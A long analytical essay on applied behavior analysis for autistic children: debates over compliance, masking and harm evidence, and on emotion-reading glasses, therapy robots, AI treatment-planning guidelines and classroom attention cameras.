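Compliance training teaches a person to follow instructions as a goal in itself. A therapist might have a child practice sitting down, putting his hands in his lap and looking at her until he does each as soon as he is told. Defenders see this as preparation, since a child who can sit and follow an instruction can go on to learn reading or cooking.

Critics worry that the therapy also teaches children that protest is useless. Max Sparrow, an autistic writer whom Mathur and colleagues quote, describes being pushed to tears as a child "with zero sense of personal power" and finding that only compliance brought relief. Lynch argues that training children out of refusing leaves them open to abuse. An abuser also gives instructions, offers treats and ignores protests, and a child who has spent years learning not to protest may not resist.

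Autistic people face a higher risk of abuse and assault. That does not establish that ABA adds to the risk, because abusers also target disabled people who never had therapy. But the worry is plausible, and a therapist can act on it with little effort by teaching children to refuse, though the lesson works only if the adult then stops. In a survey of 226 autistic adults by Chazin and colleagues, respondents strongly approved of teaching children to say "stop" or "no".

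Mathur and colleagues defend rewards in general. An employer withholds pay until the work is done, and few people call that cruel. But Mathur and colleagues object to withholding safety or comfort, such as a security blanket or a mother's embrace when a child is upset.

In *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, Leaf, Cihon and colleagues (2021) go further and defend escape extinction, in which refusing does not end the task. The group, which includes behavior analysts, parents and autistic people, argues that the procedure may be necessary at first for a child who refuses food to the point of malnourishment, though not for a healthy child who is merely picky. That is a good reason to keep the procedure available, but a very poor reason to use it on a child who doesn't want to sort colored blocks. The group also cites a review of treatments for self-injury in which 15 of 30 people responded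 to extinction with a burst of the behavior or with aggression. These reactions were less common when extinction was combined with rewards for other behavior.

### Masking

Masking means hiding autistic traits to pass as non-autistic. Rose, an autistic writer, recalls learning as he grew up that being different was dangerous. He believes ABA teaches children the same lesson, because "they get rewarded for behaving like a Neurotypical".

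Masking and distress tend to occur together. Autistic people surveyed by Bradley and colleagues linked masking to exhaustion and suicidal thoughts, although they also said it helped them take part socially. Cassidy and colleagues found a correlation between masking and suicidality. Neither result is about ABA, as Wilkenfeld and McCarthy acknowledge. Many autistic people learn to mask in the playground, without therapy, and people who are already unhappy may feel more need to mask.

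Leaf and colleagues find the claim of masking hard to support because researchers measured the children's progress with standardized, objective tests. But a test of outward behavior gives the same score to a boy who no longer wants to flap his hands and to one who is desperate to flap them but sits still.

### What Kupferstein's survey counted

The best-known figure on harm comes from *Evidence of increased PTSD symptoms in autistics exposed to applied behavior analysis* (Kupferstein, 2018). Its online questionnaire drew responses from 243 autistic adults and 217 caregivers writing about an autistic son or daughter. Of the autistic people who had received ABA, 46 percent met the survey's threshold for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). People who had received ABA were 86 percent more likely to meet it than those who had not.

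The 46 percent applies only to the ABA group, which was much smaller than the full sample of 460. A follow-up paper, Kupferstein's *Why caregivers discontinue applied behavior analysis (ABA) and choose communication-based autism interventions* (2020), puts that group at 116 people but also reports 330 people without ABA, which would leave 130. The percentage therefore represents between 53 and 60 people. *The Assessment and Treatment of Post-traumatic Stress Disorder in Autistic People*, a systematic review, lists 212 cases, which is 46 percent of the whole sample and about four times too many. Even a critique of the survey, Leaf, Ross and colleagues' *Evaluating Kupferstein's claims of the relationship of behavioral intervention to PTSS* (2018), gives the result as 46 percent "of respondents", which could lead readers to make the same mistake.

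Mathur and colleagues value the survey for autistic adults' first-hand reflections, but caregivers supplied more than three quarters of the answers about ABA. In the follow-up paper, 47 percent of caregivers reported that their child had received ABA, or about 102 children. Among the adults, 57 percent had received no intervention and 31 percent had received something else, which leaves roughly 29 who had received ABA. Parents can misjudge a child's distress in the same way that they can misjudge progress.

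Kupferstein recruited through social media, autism groups and a research registry. People with strong feelings about their therapy were probably more likely to respond, and the adults did tend to rate their satisfaction with ABA very low or very high. Adults could take part without a formal diagnosis. Kupferstein also accepted answers from "supported typists", people who type with another person's help. In controlled tests of some kinds of supported typing, such as facilitated communication, the helper turned out to be writing the messages. Because the survey did not record how many supported typists took part, nobody can tell whether they affected the results.

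A more basic problem with the questionnaire is that Kupferstein counted having had an autism intervention as the traumatic event, and so assumed part of what the survey was meant to test. Doctors diagnose PTSD only in people who have experienced or witnessed something extreme, such as a threat of death, serious injury or sexual violence, or who have had certain kinds of indirect exposure to it. Kupferstein adapted a standard PTSD checklist by replacing its references to war with references to autism interventions. A child who slept badly and couldn't concentrate could score on several items even if nothing traumatic had happened. *Ins and Outs of Applied Behavior Analysis (ABA) Intervention*, a 2025 review, notes that Kupferstein designed the questionnaire for this one study and that it is not a clinical instrument.

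Kupferstein nevertheless predicted that nearly half of autistic children would meet the PTSD criteria four weeks after starting ABA. A survey that questions people only once cannot support that prediction. The children who received ABA may also have been more distressed beforehand, since distress is one reason parents seek therapy. The publisher later attached an expression of concern to the follow-up paper over a possible error in research standards and described its investigation as unresolved. The notice does not cover the 2018 paper.

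The survey shows that some people who received ABA, or their parents, report serious distress, but it can't show how common this is or what caused it. Its weakness doesn't show that ABA is safe either, since people can be harmed without developing PTSD. Scientific American's *Does Autism Raise the Risk of PTSD?* reports that fire alarms, paperwork or a stranger's offhand comment can destabilize autistic people. A better study would assess children before therapy starts, follow them for years alongside similar children who receive something else, and measure fear and sleep as well as skills.

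### What adults remember

Longer conversations with small numbers of people give a more mixed picture. *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis* summarizes a 2023 study by Anderson in which autistic adults looked back on their therapy. Some said it had given them practical skills, the ability to recognize emotions and, in one person's words, the "gift of speech". But they put more emphasis on the harm, describing how they felt dehumanized, lost control over their own bodies and missed schoolwork because ABA came first.

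McCormack, Wong and Campbell (2022), in *If I don't Do It, I'm Out of Rhythm*, interviewed four adults in their twenties whose parents, teachers or therapists had tried to change their repetitive behavior. The four remembered rejection and self-doubt, and had since come to see themselves as different and not in need of fixing. The interviews give critics of ABA only limited support, because none of the four named ABA among their therapies. One had received an unspecified behavioral intervention, and others cognitive behavioral therapy, which Wilkenfeld and McCarthy recommend as an alternative to ABA. This suggests that trying to suppress repetitive behavior may hurt people whichever therapy is used.

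Surveys of goals support the same conclusion. For *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions* (2024), Baiden, Williams and colleagues asked 235 autistic adults to rate common aims and practices. Large majorities supported reducing danger (96 percent), teaching communication (92 percent) and toilet training (88 percent). Only 27 percent wanted therapists to reduce noncompliance, 20 percent to increase eye contact and 9 percent to reduce intense interests. About 30 percent of the respondents had received behavioral intervention as children, and the researchers couldn't establish whether that experience affected their views. Most respondents accepted that professionals should help and teach autistic children, but they disliked particular goals and would have removed them from the program.

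### The defense: old practices and access to care

Travers and Tincani (2025) argue in *In Defense of Applied Behavior Analysis and Evidence-Based Practice* that critics condemn the profession for things it stopped doing decades ago. They say nobody calls modern cancer doctors barbaric because earlier doctors bled their patients. They also give behavioral researchers some credit for closing the institutions where disabled people once lived in filth, because their studies showed that people whom others had given up on could learn.

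The analogy to bloodletting works for corporal punishment, which the profession's ethics code now rules out, but less well for the other practices. In 2024, Mathur and colleagues, who include practicing behavior analysts, listed excessive escape extinction and targeting all stimming by default among the practices that therapists should change. One residential school run by behavior analysts still uses electric shock. The school is a rare exception, but there is no comparable modern clinic for bloodletting.

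Travers and Tincani also fear that calling ABA abuse will drive families away from treatment that works and toward worthless or dangerous alternatives, such as facilitated communication. They point out that the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN), a prominent critic of ABA, has supported that technique. This is a serious reason to doubt ASAN's judgment of evidence, but it is irrelevant to whether escape extinction frightened a particular child.

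The concern about access is reasonable, since a family whose son runs into traffic could spend months on an alternative that doesn't work. But many parents have too few alternatives. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy describe schools and insurers that steer families toward ABA and may offer little else, so a parent who dislikes a clinic's goals may have nowhere else to go. Both problems would shrink if insurers paid for more than one well-tested approach.

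Travers and Tincani think every claim should be backed by evidence, and they are right to reject the PTSD figure on that basis. But by the same standard, their own statement that there is "no evidence" of harm means little, because so few researchers have looked for it.

### Reform or abolition

Some behavior analysts want to change their field rather than defend it. Mathur and colleagues propose that therapists start from the assumption that stimming does not need reducing. If a child isn't paying attention, the therapist should first try to make the lesson more rewarding or change what she is teaching. She should discuss reducing the stimming with the child and family only after several attempts have failed, and even then she might encourage stimming outside lessons. Mathur and colleagues also want therapists to accept a child's refusal, watch for side effects and monitor emotional wellbeing.

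This would be a large change for many clinics, and the profession is not well prepared for it. More than 81 percent of certified behavior analysts work with autistic clients, according to *Neurodiversity-Affirming Applied Behavior Analysis*, but the certification board requires no specific training in autism. New guides for practitioners keep appearing, such as McComas, Wilczynski and colleagues' *Ableism in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2025), which covers prejudice against disabled people. Travers and Tincani worry that therapists who fear causing offense will teach less. They also point out that supporters of "trauma-informed" ABA, a popular reform, admit that it lacks evidence as a unified approach. New methods should be tested too, although small accommodations, such as letting a child keep a security blanket, hardly need a trial first.

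Abolitionists think ABA can't be reformed because it exists to make autistic people less autistic, and a version that stopped doing so would no longer be ABA. In *Listening with Humility*, Mathur, Tarbox and colleagues (2026) put this argument to two of the field's critics, Nick Chown and Elsa Suckle, who rejected it. They replied that behavioral principles apply to everyone and that a therapist could use them while accepting autistic ways of behaving. But they were harsh about current practice, complaining that some clinics advertise themselves as neurodiversity-affirming without changing much, and that therapists record "quiet hands" as a success without checking what the child has lost.

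The philosophers Graber and Graber, who have analyzed the abolitionist demand as an ethical question, proposed in 2025 that ABA become additive, with therapists teaching new skills instead of eliminating behavior that looks autistic. If the wrong lies in taking something away from the child, an additive program mostly avoids it, and the case for abolishing the whole field is much weaker. But the proposal does less to address concerns about obedience, since a therapist can teach a new skill while ignoring every protest. It also depends on clinics labeling their goals honestly, because a clinic could list "keeps hands in lap" as a new skill in a treatment plan and the child would lose as much as before.

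In the United States, part of this dispute is about who pays. Insurers cover ABA by name, so abolishing it could end funding for the gentle, play-based programs along with the ones that critics hate. Keeping the name lets both kinds of clinic bill insurers for the same service. Rules about particular goals and procedures would do more for children than a decision to keep or abolish ABA as a whole.

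### Who speaks for people who cannot say

Most of the autistic critics can write essays or answer surveys. People with profound autism have a severe intellectual disability or little or no language, and need care throughout their lives. In *Applied Behavior Analysis in the Crosshairs*, Lutz (2025) argues that neurodiversity advocates wrongly assume such people have ordinary intelligence hidden behind a disability. Lutz, whose adult son has severe autism, calls this the "intact mind" assumption and thinks it motivates campaigns against ABA, sheltered jobs and group housing. If the assumption is wrong, articulate autistic adults who oppose ABA may be opposing something that people with profound autism need.

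The research doesn't answer this point. Baiden and colleagues' respondents were diagnosed at an average age of about 25, which suggests few had obvious and severe disabilities as toddlers. McCormack and colleagues excluded people with a current intellectual disability. Mathur and colleagues' 2024 review covers autistic people who could describe their experience in speech or writing.

Parents know things about their children that surveys can't capture. A mother may recognize that one kind of hum means contentment and another means that her son is about to hit himself. But she also has to live with the humming and may be exhausted, and her real relief when it stops isn't evidence about how he feels.

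An autistic adult who has found a supermarket unbearable can suggest causes of distress that a parent might not think of, such as a flickering light. But neither that experience nor a parent's love makes someone an expert on whether another person who doesn't speak would prefer to learn to use picture cards.

So neither group can claim to speak for people with profound autism in general. Wilkenfeld and McCarthy distinguish between having the authority to decide for someone and knowing what that person wants. Parents usually need the authority, since somebody has to choose. They can make better choices if they ask autistic adults what an experience might be like and treat the child's own behavior as evidence about this particular child. A boy who runs to the door when his therapist arrives gives them some information, as does a boy who hides under the table. A child who doesn't speak can still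 communicate, although a parent can misread the signs.

### Stimming and self-injury

Wilkenfeld and McCarthy make one exception to their case against ABA, for autistic children with pica, a condition in which people eat things that are not food. Swallowing screws would still be dangerous however tolerant other people became, so therapists may use ABA to prevent it if no gentler method works.

The same reasoning can help with other goals. One can ask whether the behavior would still hurt the child if everyone around her were as patient and accommodating as they reasonably could be. A girl who bangs her head against a wall injures herself even when she is alone, so an adult who wants her to stop is acting for her sake. If she flaps her hands, the problem usually disappears once other people stop minding, so the goal of stopping the flapping mainly serves them. Baiden and colleagues' respondents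 made much the same distinction. Ninety-one percent of them supported reducing self-injury, and 12 percent supported reducing repetitive movements.

Hand flapping becomes a harder case when other people treat the child badly for it. Leaf and colleagues argue that therapists have to prepare clients for a world that is less accepting than it should be. A girl whose classmates mock her every day can't wait for society to improve. Helping her blend in could be for her benefit, but her teacher should first try to stop the mockery, and the girl should want the help. She might decide to flap at home and squeeze a ball in her pocket at school. Leaf and colleagues say they want people to be able to choose whether to adapt. She has that choice only if she can keep flapping without losing a reward or disappointing her therapist.

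Even reducing self-injury, which seems a simpler goal, can become a bad goal when adults measure only what they can see. Suppose a boy who cannot speak hits his jaw 40 times a day because he has a toothache. Someone acting for the boy would look in his mouth for the cause. A therapist might instead bring the count down to zero by blocking his hand and rewarding him for keeping it still. The house would be quieter and his parents less frightened, but he would still have the toothache.

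## Glasses, robots and clinic software that train autistic children

Affective computing is technology that infers or responds to emotion using faces, voices, posture or body signals. Its researchers took an early interest in autism because computers, like many autistic people, have trouble reading feelings from a face or a tone of voice. *Affective Computing and Autism* (el Kaliouby, Picard and Baron-Cohen, 2006) set out an ambitious plan for combining the two fields, in which autistic people who had worked out rules for following a conversation could teach them to engineers, who could then build devices that did some of the work for them.

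### The hope in 2006

The plan was to help autistic people read other people's feelings and share their own. A wearable camera could analyze other people's faces and tell the wearer what those people probably felt. Even humans find this hard, and a panel of 18 viewers labeled only 54 percent of filmed expressions correctly. Other sensors could take readings from the wearer, who might then share them. One glove glowed more brightly as the skin's electrical conductance rose, which happens under stress or excitement. A pair of glasses let students signal confusion to a teacher anonymously.

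El Kaliouby and colleagues intended the wearer to control the sensors. "The wearer can take it off, or turn it off, or leave it," they wrote, comparing the sensors to a hearing aid or a pair of spectacles. They preferred devices that did not try to "fix" people, and they wanted the autistic person's own consent where possible, or a parent's for a young child.

They foresaw some of the risks. Anyone who can see a person's emotional state can use it to manipulate that person. And people who know that an autistic colleague is wearing an emotion reader may expect quicker responses, so the device could add to the social pressure it is meant to relieve.

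Some of the researchers' own ideas gave the wearer less control. Parents could "eyejack" a child's field of view, watching through a camera on the child's head and labeling events from a distance. The researchers also found that an autistic person wearing a face-reading camera might not look at the other person, so the camera filmed the floor or a shirt pocket. The software needed a face in the picture, so one remedy they suggested was glasses that detect eye contact and encourage the wearer to look at faces. They also suggested a gentler solution, a chest camera pointed at the wearer's own face. In a planned study, the autistic student and the teacher would both wear one so that neither felt singled out.

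Over the next twenty years, engineers worked mostly on teaching autistic children to read other people. They also built sensors that read autistic people, but the readings tend to go to adults. *QU team develops AI device to detect distress in autistic kids* (Varghese, 2026) describes a recent example from Qatar University. Such a device could greatly help a boy who can't tell anyone about his toothache, if the adult who gets the alert looks for the cause.

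### What the glasses rewarded

Superpower Glass, which a team at Stanford University developed in the 2010s, was an attempt to turn emotion reading into home therapy. It ran on Google Glass, a light headset with a display at the edge of the wearer's vision. The headset filmed the people in front of the child and sent the video to a smartphone, where software looked for faces and sorted each expression into one of seven emotions or a neutral category. When the software found a face, the display showed a green border, and the system then gave the emotion as an emoji, a written word or a voice. In their IEEE Spectrum article *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids “See” Emotions*, the developers explain that they also had the software learn each relative's resting face, so that a grandfather with a furrowed brow would not always register as angry.

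The green border was originally meant to show the child that the software was tracking a face, so that he would not wait for an emoji that wasn't coming. The developers later came to see it as a treatment in itself, because it lit up whenever the child looked at someone. If children look at faces more often because of the light, it is reinforcement in the behavior analyst's sense. *Superpower Glass* (2020) describes a custom-built infrared eye tracker that the system could also use to record how much eye contact the child made.

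Many parents were delighted that their children looked at faces more. *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* describes a home pilot with no comparison group, in which 12 of 14 families reported more eye contact. "My son is looking into my face," one parent wrote to the developers. Dennis Wall, who led the project, recalls in Stanford Children's Health's *Google Glass Helps Kids with Autism Read Facial Expressions, Stanford Study Finds* that some parents also passed on teachers' remarks about a child taking more part in class. But few of the autistic adults in Baiden and colleagues' survey shared the goal of more eye contact, and a child who looks away may still be listening.

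The developers illustrate the benefits with a scene at dinnertime. A mother rushing to serve the meal has just put out the silverware, and her son Jimmy is putting it back in its drawer because he wants it in order. She shouts. The glasses show him an angry face, and he wonders whether he should stop and ask her what is wrong. Most children would want to know why someone is shouting at them, so this could be useful to Jimmy. The glasses don't give his mother similar help in understanding him, though she may learn that the pile of forks bothered him if they use the app to watch the video together afterward.

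The glasses were also a temporary course of treatment, unlike a hearing aid, which people keep using. Children would wear them for 20 minutes a few times a week over six weeks, and then manage without them.

### The 2019 trial and what came after

Medical Xpress' *Digital intervention ups socialization in children with autism* (2019) summarizes a randomized trial of the glasses by Catalin Voss and colleagues. The trial enrolled 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 who were already receiving ABA. The researchers assigned 40 to use the glasses as well and 31 to continue with ABA alone. Families with glasses were supposed to hold four 20-minute sessions a week for six weeks, three with a parent and one with the child's therapist.

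The researchers compared the groups on four main measures. Because running more tests raises the chance of a false positive, they divided the usual threshold for statistical significance by four, from 0.05 to 0.0125. Only one measure met it, the socialization part of the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, a standard assessment of everyday skills. Children with the glasses gained 4.58 points more on it than the others (p = 0.005), which the researchers considered comparable to the gains from standard therapy. The other three measures also favored the glasses, but the differences were not statistically significant.

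Parents supplied the answers for the one successful measure, and they knew whether their child had the glasses. *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say* (Furfaro, 2019) collected criticism from other researchers. Two of the unsuccessful measures tested emotion recognition, the skill the glasses were supposed to teach. Connie Kasari, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Furfaro that most autistic children can already recognize an emotion but have trouble knowing what to do about it. In the developers' own lab study with an early prototype, 16 autistic children and 17 others differed only subtly in how accurately they identified emotions, according to *Toward Continuous Social Phenotyping*.

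The glasses may also have had little to do with the improvement. A mother in the glasses group played with her child three times a week, which could help the child socially without any technology. Families in the control group had no such sessions. The developers admitted in IEEE Spectrum that "we don't really know why" the system works, and they listed extra time together as one possible reason. A comparison group that played the same games with the display switched off would have helped show whether the technology mattered.

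According to Furfaro, 35 of the 71 participants dropped out, 19 of them before the treatment phase ended. The dropout figure covers both groups, so it is weak evidence that children disliked the glasses. Families who had the glasses used them for only about half the recommended time, which is stronger evidence. Jonathan Green, a child psychiatrist at the University of Manchester, suggested that children may have found the device uncomfortable or felt that it interfered with natural conversation.

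Six weeks after the treatment ended, the gain on the Vineland scale had disappeared. That is a failure for a therapy, but it would matter much less for an aid like spectacles, which only need to work while someone is wearing them. An autistic teenager who worries that her friends are annoyed with her might be glad to switch the glasses on at lunch. But the researchers had tested the glasses as therapy, and Cognoa, a company that Wall founded, planned to sell them as therapy. Cognoa held an exclusive license from Stanford and had raised more than $20 million in venture capital.

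Stanford started another trial in September 2019 to find out which part of the system was responsible for its effects. One group used a version that focused on looking at faces, and the other used one that focused on emotions. trials.co's *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass* shows that both main outcomes again came from parents' ratings, although the plan also included a structured observation of the child. COVID-19 stopped the trial with 20 children enrolled. Because every child had glasses, even a complete trial could not have separated the effect of the glasses from the effect of extra play. Google stopped selling the headset in March 2023, according to PC Gamer's *Google officially discontinues the last of its Glass headsets*, though Cognoa had intended to support other brands.

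Other researchers pursued similar goals with different technology. *The Effectiveness of an Augmented Reality-Based Early Intervention Program* is about games for increasing eye contact. It also reviews a case study in which a 13-year-old improved on some social measures after 16 ten-minute sessions with smart glasses, though with only one child, the improvement could easily have had other causes. *EMooly* (2026) presents an AI system that adapts stories about emotions to a child's surroundings and preferences, with a caregiver taking part, but adults still choose what the stories teach.

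*Effects of a Nonwearable Digital Therapeutic Intervention on Preschoolers With Autism* describes a randomized trial in China of a virtual-reality therapy with 78 children aged 3 to 6. The main outcome was again measured by a checklist that parents filled in. The researchers chose a nonwearable design because problems with "cooperation and compliance" had kept autistic preschoolers from using wearable devices. This solves a practical problem for the therapist, but it also removes one of the few clear ways a four-year-old can refuse, which is to pull off the headset. In 2006, el Kaliouby and colleagues had counted on the wearer being able to take the device off.

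### Robots that pursue a therapist's goal

Most therapy robots for autistic and other neurodivergent children have relied on the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which an operator makes the robot talk and move by remote control. Because this is slow and expensive, researchers proposed supervised autonomy, in which a therapist, psychologist or teacher sets a goal and the robot pursues it without instructions for each move. If the goal is taking turns, for example, the robot rolls a ball to the child, waits, asks for it back if nothing happens, and praises the child for returning it.

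This keeps a professional in charge of the goal, but it doesn't give the child a say in it. It also removes a natural check, because a robot will keep asking for the ball unless someone has programmed it to stop, while an adult who has asked ten times may begin to wonder whether the child is tired or unwell.

In *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots*, Li, Schijve and colleagues (2025) combined supervised autonomy with a language model. Their robot, MiRo-E, looks like a small animal with movable ears and a wagging tail. It sat between a parent and a child during a LEGO game that the researchers had designed to be stressful. Only one player could see the building instructions, only the other could touch the bricks, and they had 15 minutes to finish.

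Researchers watched the pair and remotely triggered a response when they saw a problem from a prepared list. The language model then produced the robot's words from a prompt written for that problem, and the robot made matching movements. So people decided when the robot should step in and what it should try to achieve.

The robot prompted the parent as well as the child, which is fairer than what most such systems do. When the two argued, it led both in a breathing exercise. When the child made progress, it encouraged the parent to praise her. When the child lost concentration, it used light humor to bring her back to the game.

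One of the responses is more troubling. If the researchers saw stressful physical contact, such as one player controlling the other's movements, the robot would explain the benefits of gentle touch to the parent. It would also lower its head, half close its eyes to look sad, and invite the child to cheer it up by petting it. A girl whose father has just grabbed her hand may want to be left alone, but the robot would ask her to comfort it. The list has no response for a child who wants to stop playing.

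The team tried the robot with two pairs, a 10-year-old girl with ADHD and her mother, and a 10-year-old autistic girl and her father. Li and colleagues report positive effects on how the parents and children interacted, along with technical problems. A test with two pairs can reveal faults in a prototype but can't show that it calms anyone. One solid protection was that the researchers ran the speech and language models on local computers, because data protection rules prevented them from uploading the families' speech to web services.

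A more commanding robot is already in use in some special schools and rehabilitation centers in Fujian, in southeastern China. *人工智能赋能孤独症辅助筛查与康复训练 “星星的孩子”康复或有新途径* (2026), a Chinese news report from 中国新闻网, describes a classroom scene in which the robot, a humanoid on wheels, tells an autistic child to raise their left hand. The robot lifts its own arm and the child copies it. During the exercise, the child wears a headset that records electrical activity in the brain (an electroencephalogram, or EEG), and software analyzes the signals for attention and response.

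The 中国新闻网 report quotes no children, but the adults in it give sensible reasons for using the robot. A teacher says she sometimes has to repeat one instruction many times, and the robot can take over some of this work. A mother says her son likes electronics, was more relaxed with the robot than in ordinary lessons, and used full sentences somewhat more often afterward. The teacher also points out that a robot can't hug a child who has lost control of his emotions.

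A boy who loves gadgets may well enjoy these lessons, and copying a movement can be a step toward other skills. But raising a hand on command is of little use to him in itself. Even an accurate measure of his attention to the robot could not show whether the exercise led to anything he values. Adults can also use the headset to look for boredom, which a child can normally keep to himself.

*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (Rizvi, 2025) reviews research on robots for autistic people. It cites earlier work in which autistic children preferred robots that don't look human, but only 13.9 percent of the studies it reviewed used robots of that kind. Researchers tended to give the more human-looking robots the role of mentors, diagnosing autistic people or helping them become more like everyone else. Most of the studies did not include autistic people in the design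 stage, and nearly a fifth did not include their perspectives at any stage.

### Whose purposes the technology serves

Spiel, Frauenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Agency of Autistic Children in Technology Research*, reviewed a wider range of technology, including robots, games, tablet apps and wearable sensors. Their searches in April 2017 found 2,083 items on technology and autistic children. They kept 318 after reading the abstracts, and 185 papers from 148 projects after a closer look. Each paper had to cover the design or evaluation of a technology for autistic children under ten. The reviewers then coded the papers inductively, deriving their categories from the papers instead of fixing them in advance. A paper with two purposes received two codes, so they assigned 199 codes in all.

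The research was coded under six broad purposes: behavior analysis, assistive technology, education, social skills, therapy and wellbeing. Assistive technology, such as aids that help a child communicate, accounted for only 22 of the 199 codes. Behavior analysis, in which a system records the child and interprets the data, often for a therapist or a diagnosis, accounted for about 25. Social interaction was the most common keyword after autism itself. Researchers had put a great deal of work into helping autistic children understand other people, but only one paper aimed to teach classmates to understand autistic children.

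The children also had little influence on the designs. About three quarters of the papers described designs based on the researchers' own reading. Outsiders such as teachers, therapists or relatives helped with the design in 21 of the 148 projects, and only 10 projects involved the children who were the intended users. No behavior-analysis project used participatory design. Spiel and colleagues concluded that autistic children had become a secondary audience for technology whose purposes other people had defined.

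Two of the reviewers had designed technology with autistic children and said they wanted to know how their work differed from the rest. They may have been inclined to judge other projects harshly, but that wouldn't explain why so few involved children. Parsons et al. (2019) reviewed comments from seminars attended by more than 240 people, including autistic people, and reached the compatible conclusion that some practices in autism technology research were exclusionary.

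An adult's goal isn't wrong just because a child did not choose it, and we can't tell from the review how many of the adults' goals the children would have accepted. The projects' designers could have learned more about this by involving the children.

### A system that offers the child words

AACessTalk supports conversation between parents and autistic children who speak very little. Xiang and colleagues write that it gives the child vocabulary cards that fit the conversation and guides the parent in conducting it. Eleven parent-child pairs used it at home for two weeks.

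Suppose a father asks his daughter about school, and her cards include "friend", "lunch" and "noisy". If she picks "noisy", he learns something he hadn't thought to ask about. No one has to decide beforehand that this is the right answer, whereas the autism agent praises only relevant replies. The father has to adapt too, by giving her time and building on what she chose.

She can still say only what the cards let her say. If she wants to end the conversation, she needs a card for that, and software that picks words by topic might not offer one. A two-week trial is also too short to establish whether families keep using the system after the novelty wears off. But most of the autistic adults in Baiden and colleagues' survey supported teaching communication, which also makes it easier for a child to object.

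### Software that drafts the treatment plan

AI that a child never sees can still influence the child's therapy. In applied behavior analysis (ABA) clinics, it can draft treatment goals, analyze session data, summarize progress and handle billing. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium for Applied Behavior Analysis (AIC-ABA), a working group of behavior analysts, researchers and AI specialists, sets out ethical guidelines for these uses in *Artificial Intelligence and Behavior Analysis* (2025). The group's steering committee includes academics, a clinical director at a therapy provider and an employee of CentralReach, which sells software to clinics. AIC-ABA discloses that it used language models to help write the guidelines and that its members reviewed the text.

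A therapist might enter notes about a six-year-old who leaves his chair and avoids looking at her. The software might then suggest that he learn to stay seated for ten minutes and make eye contact when called. Both goals are easy to measure and easy to accept at the end of a long day. If the developers trained the software on old treatment plans, it will probably suggest what therapists used to choose, including goals that some of them now regret.

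Under the consortium's guidelines, behavior analysts remain accountable for everything AI produces in their practice and should treat a drafted goal as a starting point to review and adapt to the client. This accountability is sensible because a professional board can discipline a therapist but not a computer program. But clinics buy such software partly to save time, and careful review takes time. A clinic could learn a lot by counting how often its therapists reject or rewrite the suggested goals. The guidelines call for regular evaluation but not for this count.

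For high-stakes AI, including systems that recommend treatment, AIC-ABA calls for full disclosure and informed consent. Clinics should explain how clients can revoke consent and what would happen if they did. They should also disclose which groups the system's data did not represent equally, and make every reasonable effort to use plain language. Clients and caregivers should be able to find out how much AI influenced a decision, and to question or appeal it. A mother could use this process to learn that software had proposed the eye contact goal for her son, and to ask for a different one. However, the clinic that adopted the goal would hear her appeal, because the guidelines do not require an outside reviewer for complaints.

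The guidelines never mention assent, which is a sign of willingness from someone who cannot legally consent. That person can withdraw it at any moment. The omission is serious because many clients in this field are young children whose parents sign the forms. If a boy cries every time a certain exercise begins, nothing in the guidelines' consent process requires anyone to treat that as a refusal. Other professional rules, which the consortium tells its readers to follow, may still protect him. But session-tracking software could easily log refusals alongside correct answers, and the guidelines would have been a good place to recommend this.

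AIC-ABA does address coercion, warning that people could repurpose helpful tools for punishment or surveillance, or use risk predictions to deny someone services. It calls on behavior analysts to press for safeguards against such uses, put the client's dignity, autonomy and wellbeing first, resist ableism, and involve the affected communities in designing AI tools.

These are good principles, but they treat coercion mainly as a misuse of tools with a legitimate purpose. A program that helps a therapist reduce a child's refusals can be coercive while working as its designers intended. The advice on measuring results has the same problem, because having clinicians check whether AI helps or hinders progress toward the client's goals is useful only if those goals were worth pursuing.

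The consortium cannot enforce its guidelines. It is not an accrediting body and, by its own account, has no authority over organizations or behavior analysts. Clinics must still obey privacy laws and licensing rules, but a clinic that adopted AI-written treatment goals without reading them would face no penalty from the consortium.

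## Classroom systems that score attention and emotion

A therapy robot usually works with one child, but a classroom camera can film 40 pupils or 150 students at once, most of whom have no diagnosis and never asked for help with their behavior. Schools and universities buy such systems to take attendance, judge teaching, or find pupils who have stopped following the lesson. Finding those pupils is the best reason to have a system, but it is also the hardest of the three tasks to do with a camera.

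### From a camera to a score

The software locates the faces and bodies in each video frame and measures features such as head angle, gaze direction or the position of the corners of the mouth. A model trained on labeled pictures then uses those features to assign a label, such as "engaged", "sleeping" or "happy". The system totals the labels over a lesson or a whole class to produce a score, which goes to a teacher or a manager.

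Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in eastern China had three such cameras above the blackboard. According to The Educator's *One school's controversial use of AI tech in classrooms*, the software took attendance by checking pupils' faces against a database of names. It also assessed whether they were enjoying the class and paying attention, and alerted the teacher to anyone it classed as distracted.

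The proxy measure enters when people label the training pictures. A camera can record that a girl has tilted her head forward by 40 degrees, but "distracted" is a guess about what the tilt means. The labelers made that guess in advance, so the system may score her as distracted when she is taking notes.

Totaling the labels loses more information. A class in which everyone stops paying attention for four minutes can get the same score as one in which one student sleeps through the lesson, though the teacher should respond differently to each.

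Who receives the score also matters. A teacher who gets an alert can ask the student what is wrong, so a mistake does little harm. An administrator who gets a monthly average can't check it this way, and will probably use it to compare teachers. Peking University's *Sun Yat-sen University's AI-powered Classroom Teaching Evaluation Reform System* describes a platform that sends feedback to both teachers and administrators.

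### The heads-up rate at Nanjing University

In the summer of 2026, Nanjing University, one of China's most selective, installed "smart classroom" equipment in 113 rooms on its Xianlin campus under a contract worth about 31.5 million yuan. That autumn, students received a notice that the system would record attendance for a week. A screenshot then circulated online, showing a lecture hall above a row of statistics. China Digital Times' *Translations* (2026) gives the figures in English: 159 students expected, 95 present, 70 late, an attendance rate of 59.75 percent and a "heads-up rate" of 92.63 percent.

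The heads-up rate is the share of students whose heads are raised, here 88 of the 95 people in the room. This high rate makes the lecture look better than it was, because four in ten students had not come and most of those who had were late. Many also had computers open, and a student can watch a film on a laptop with his head up.

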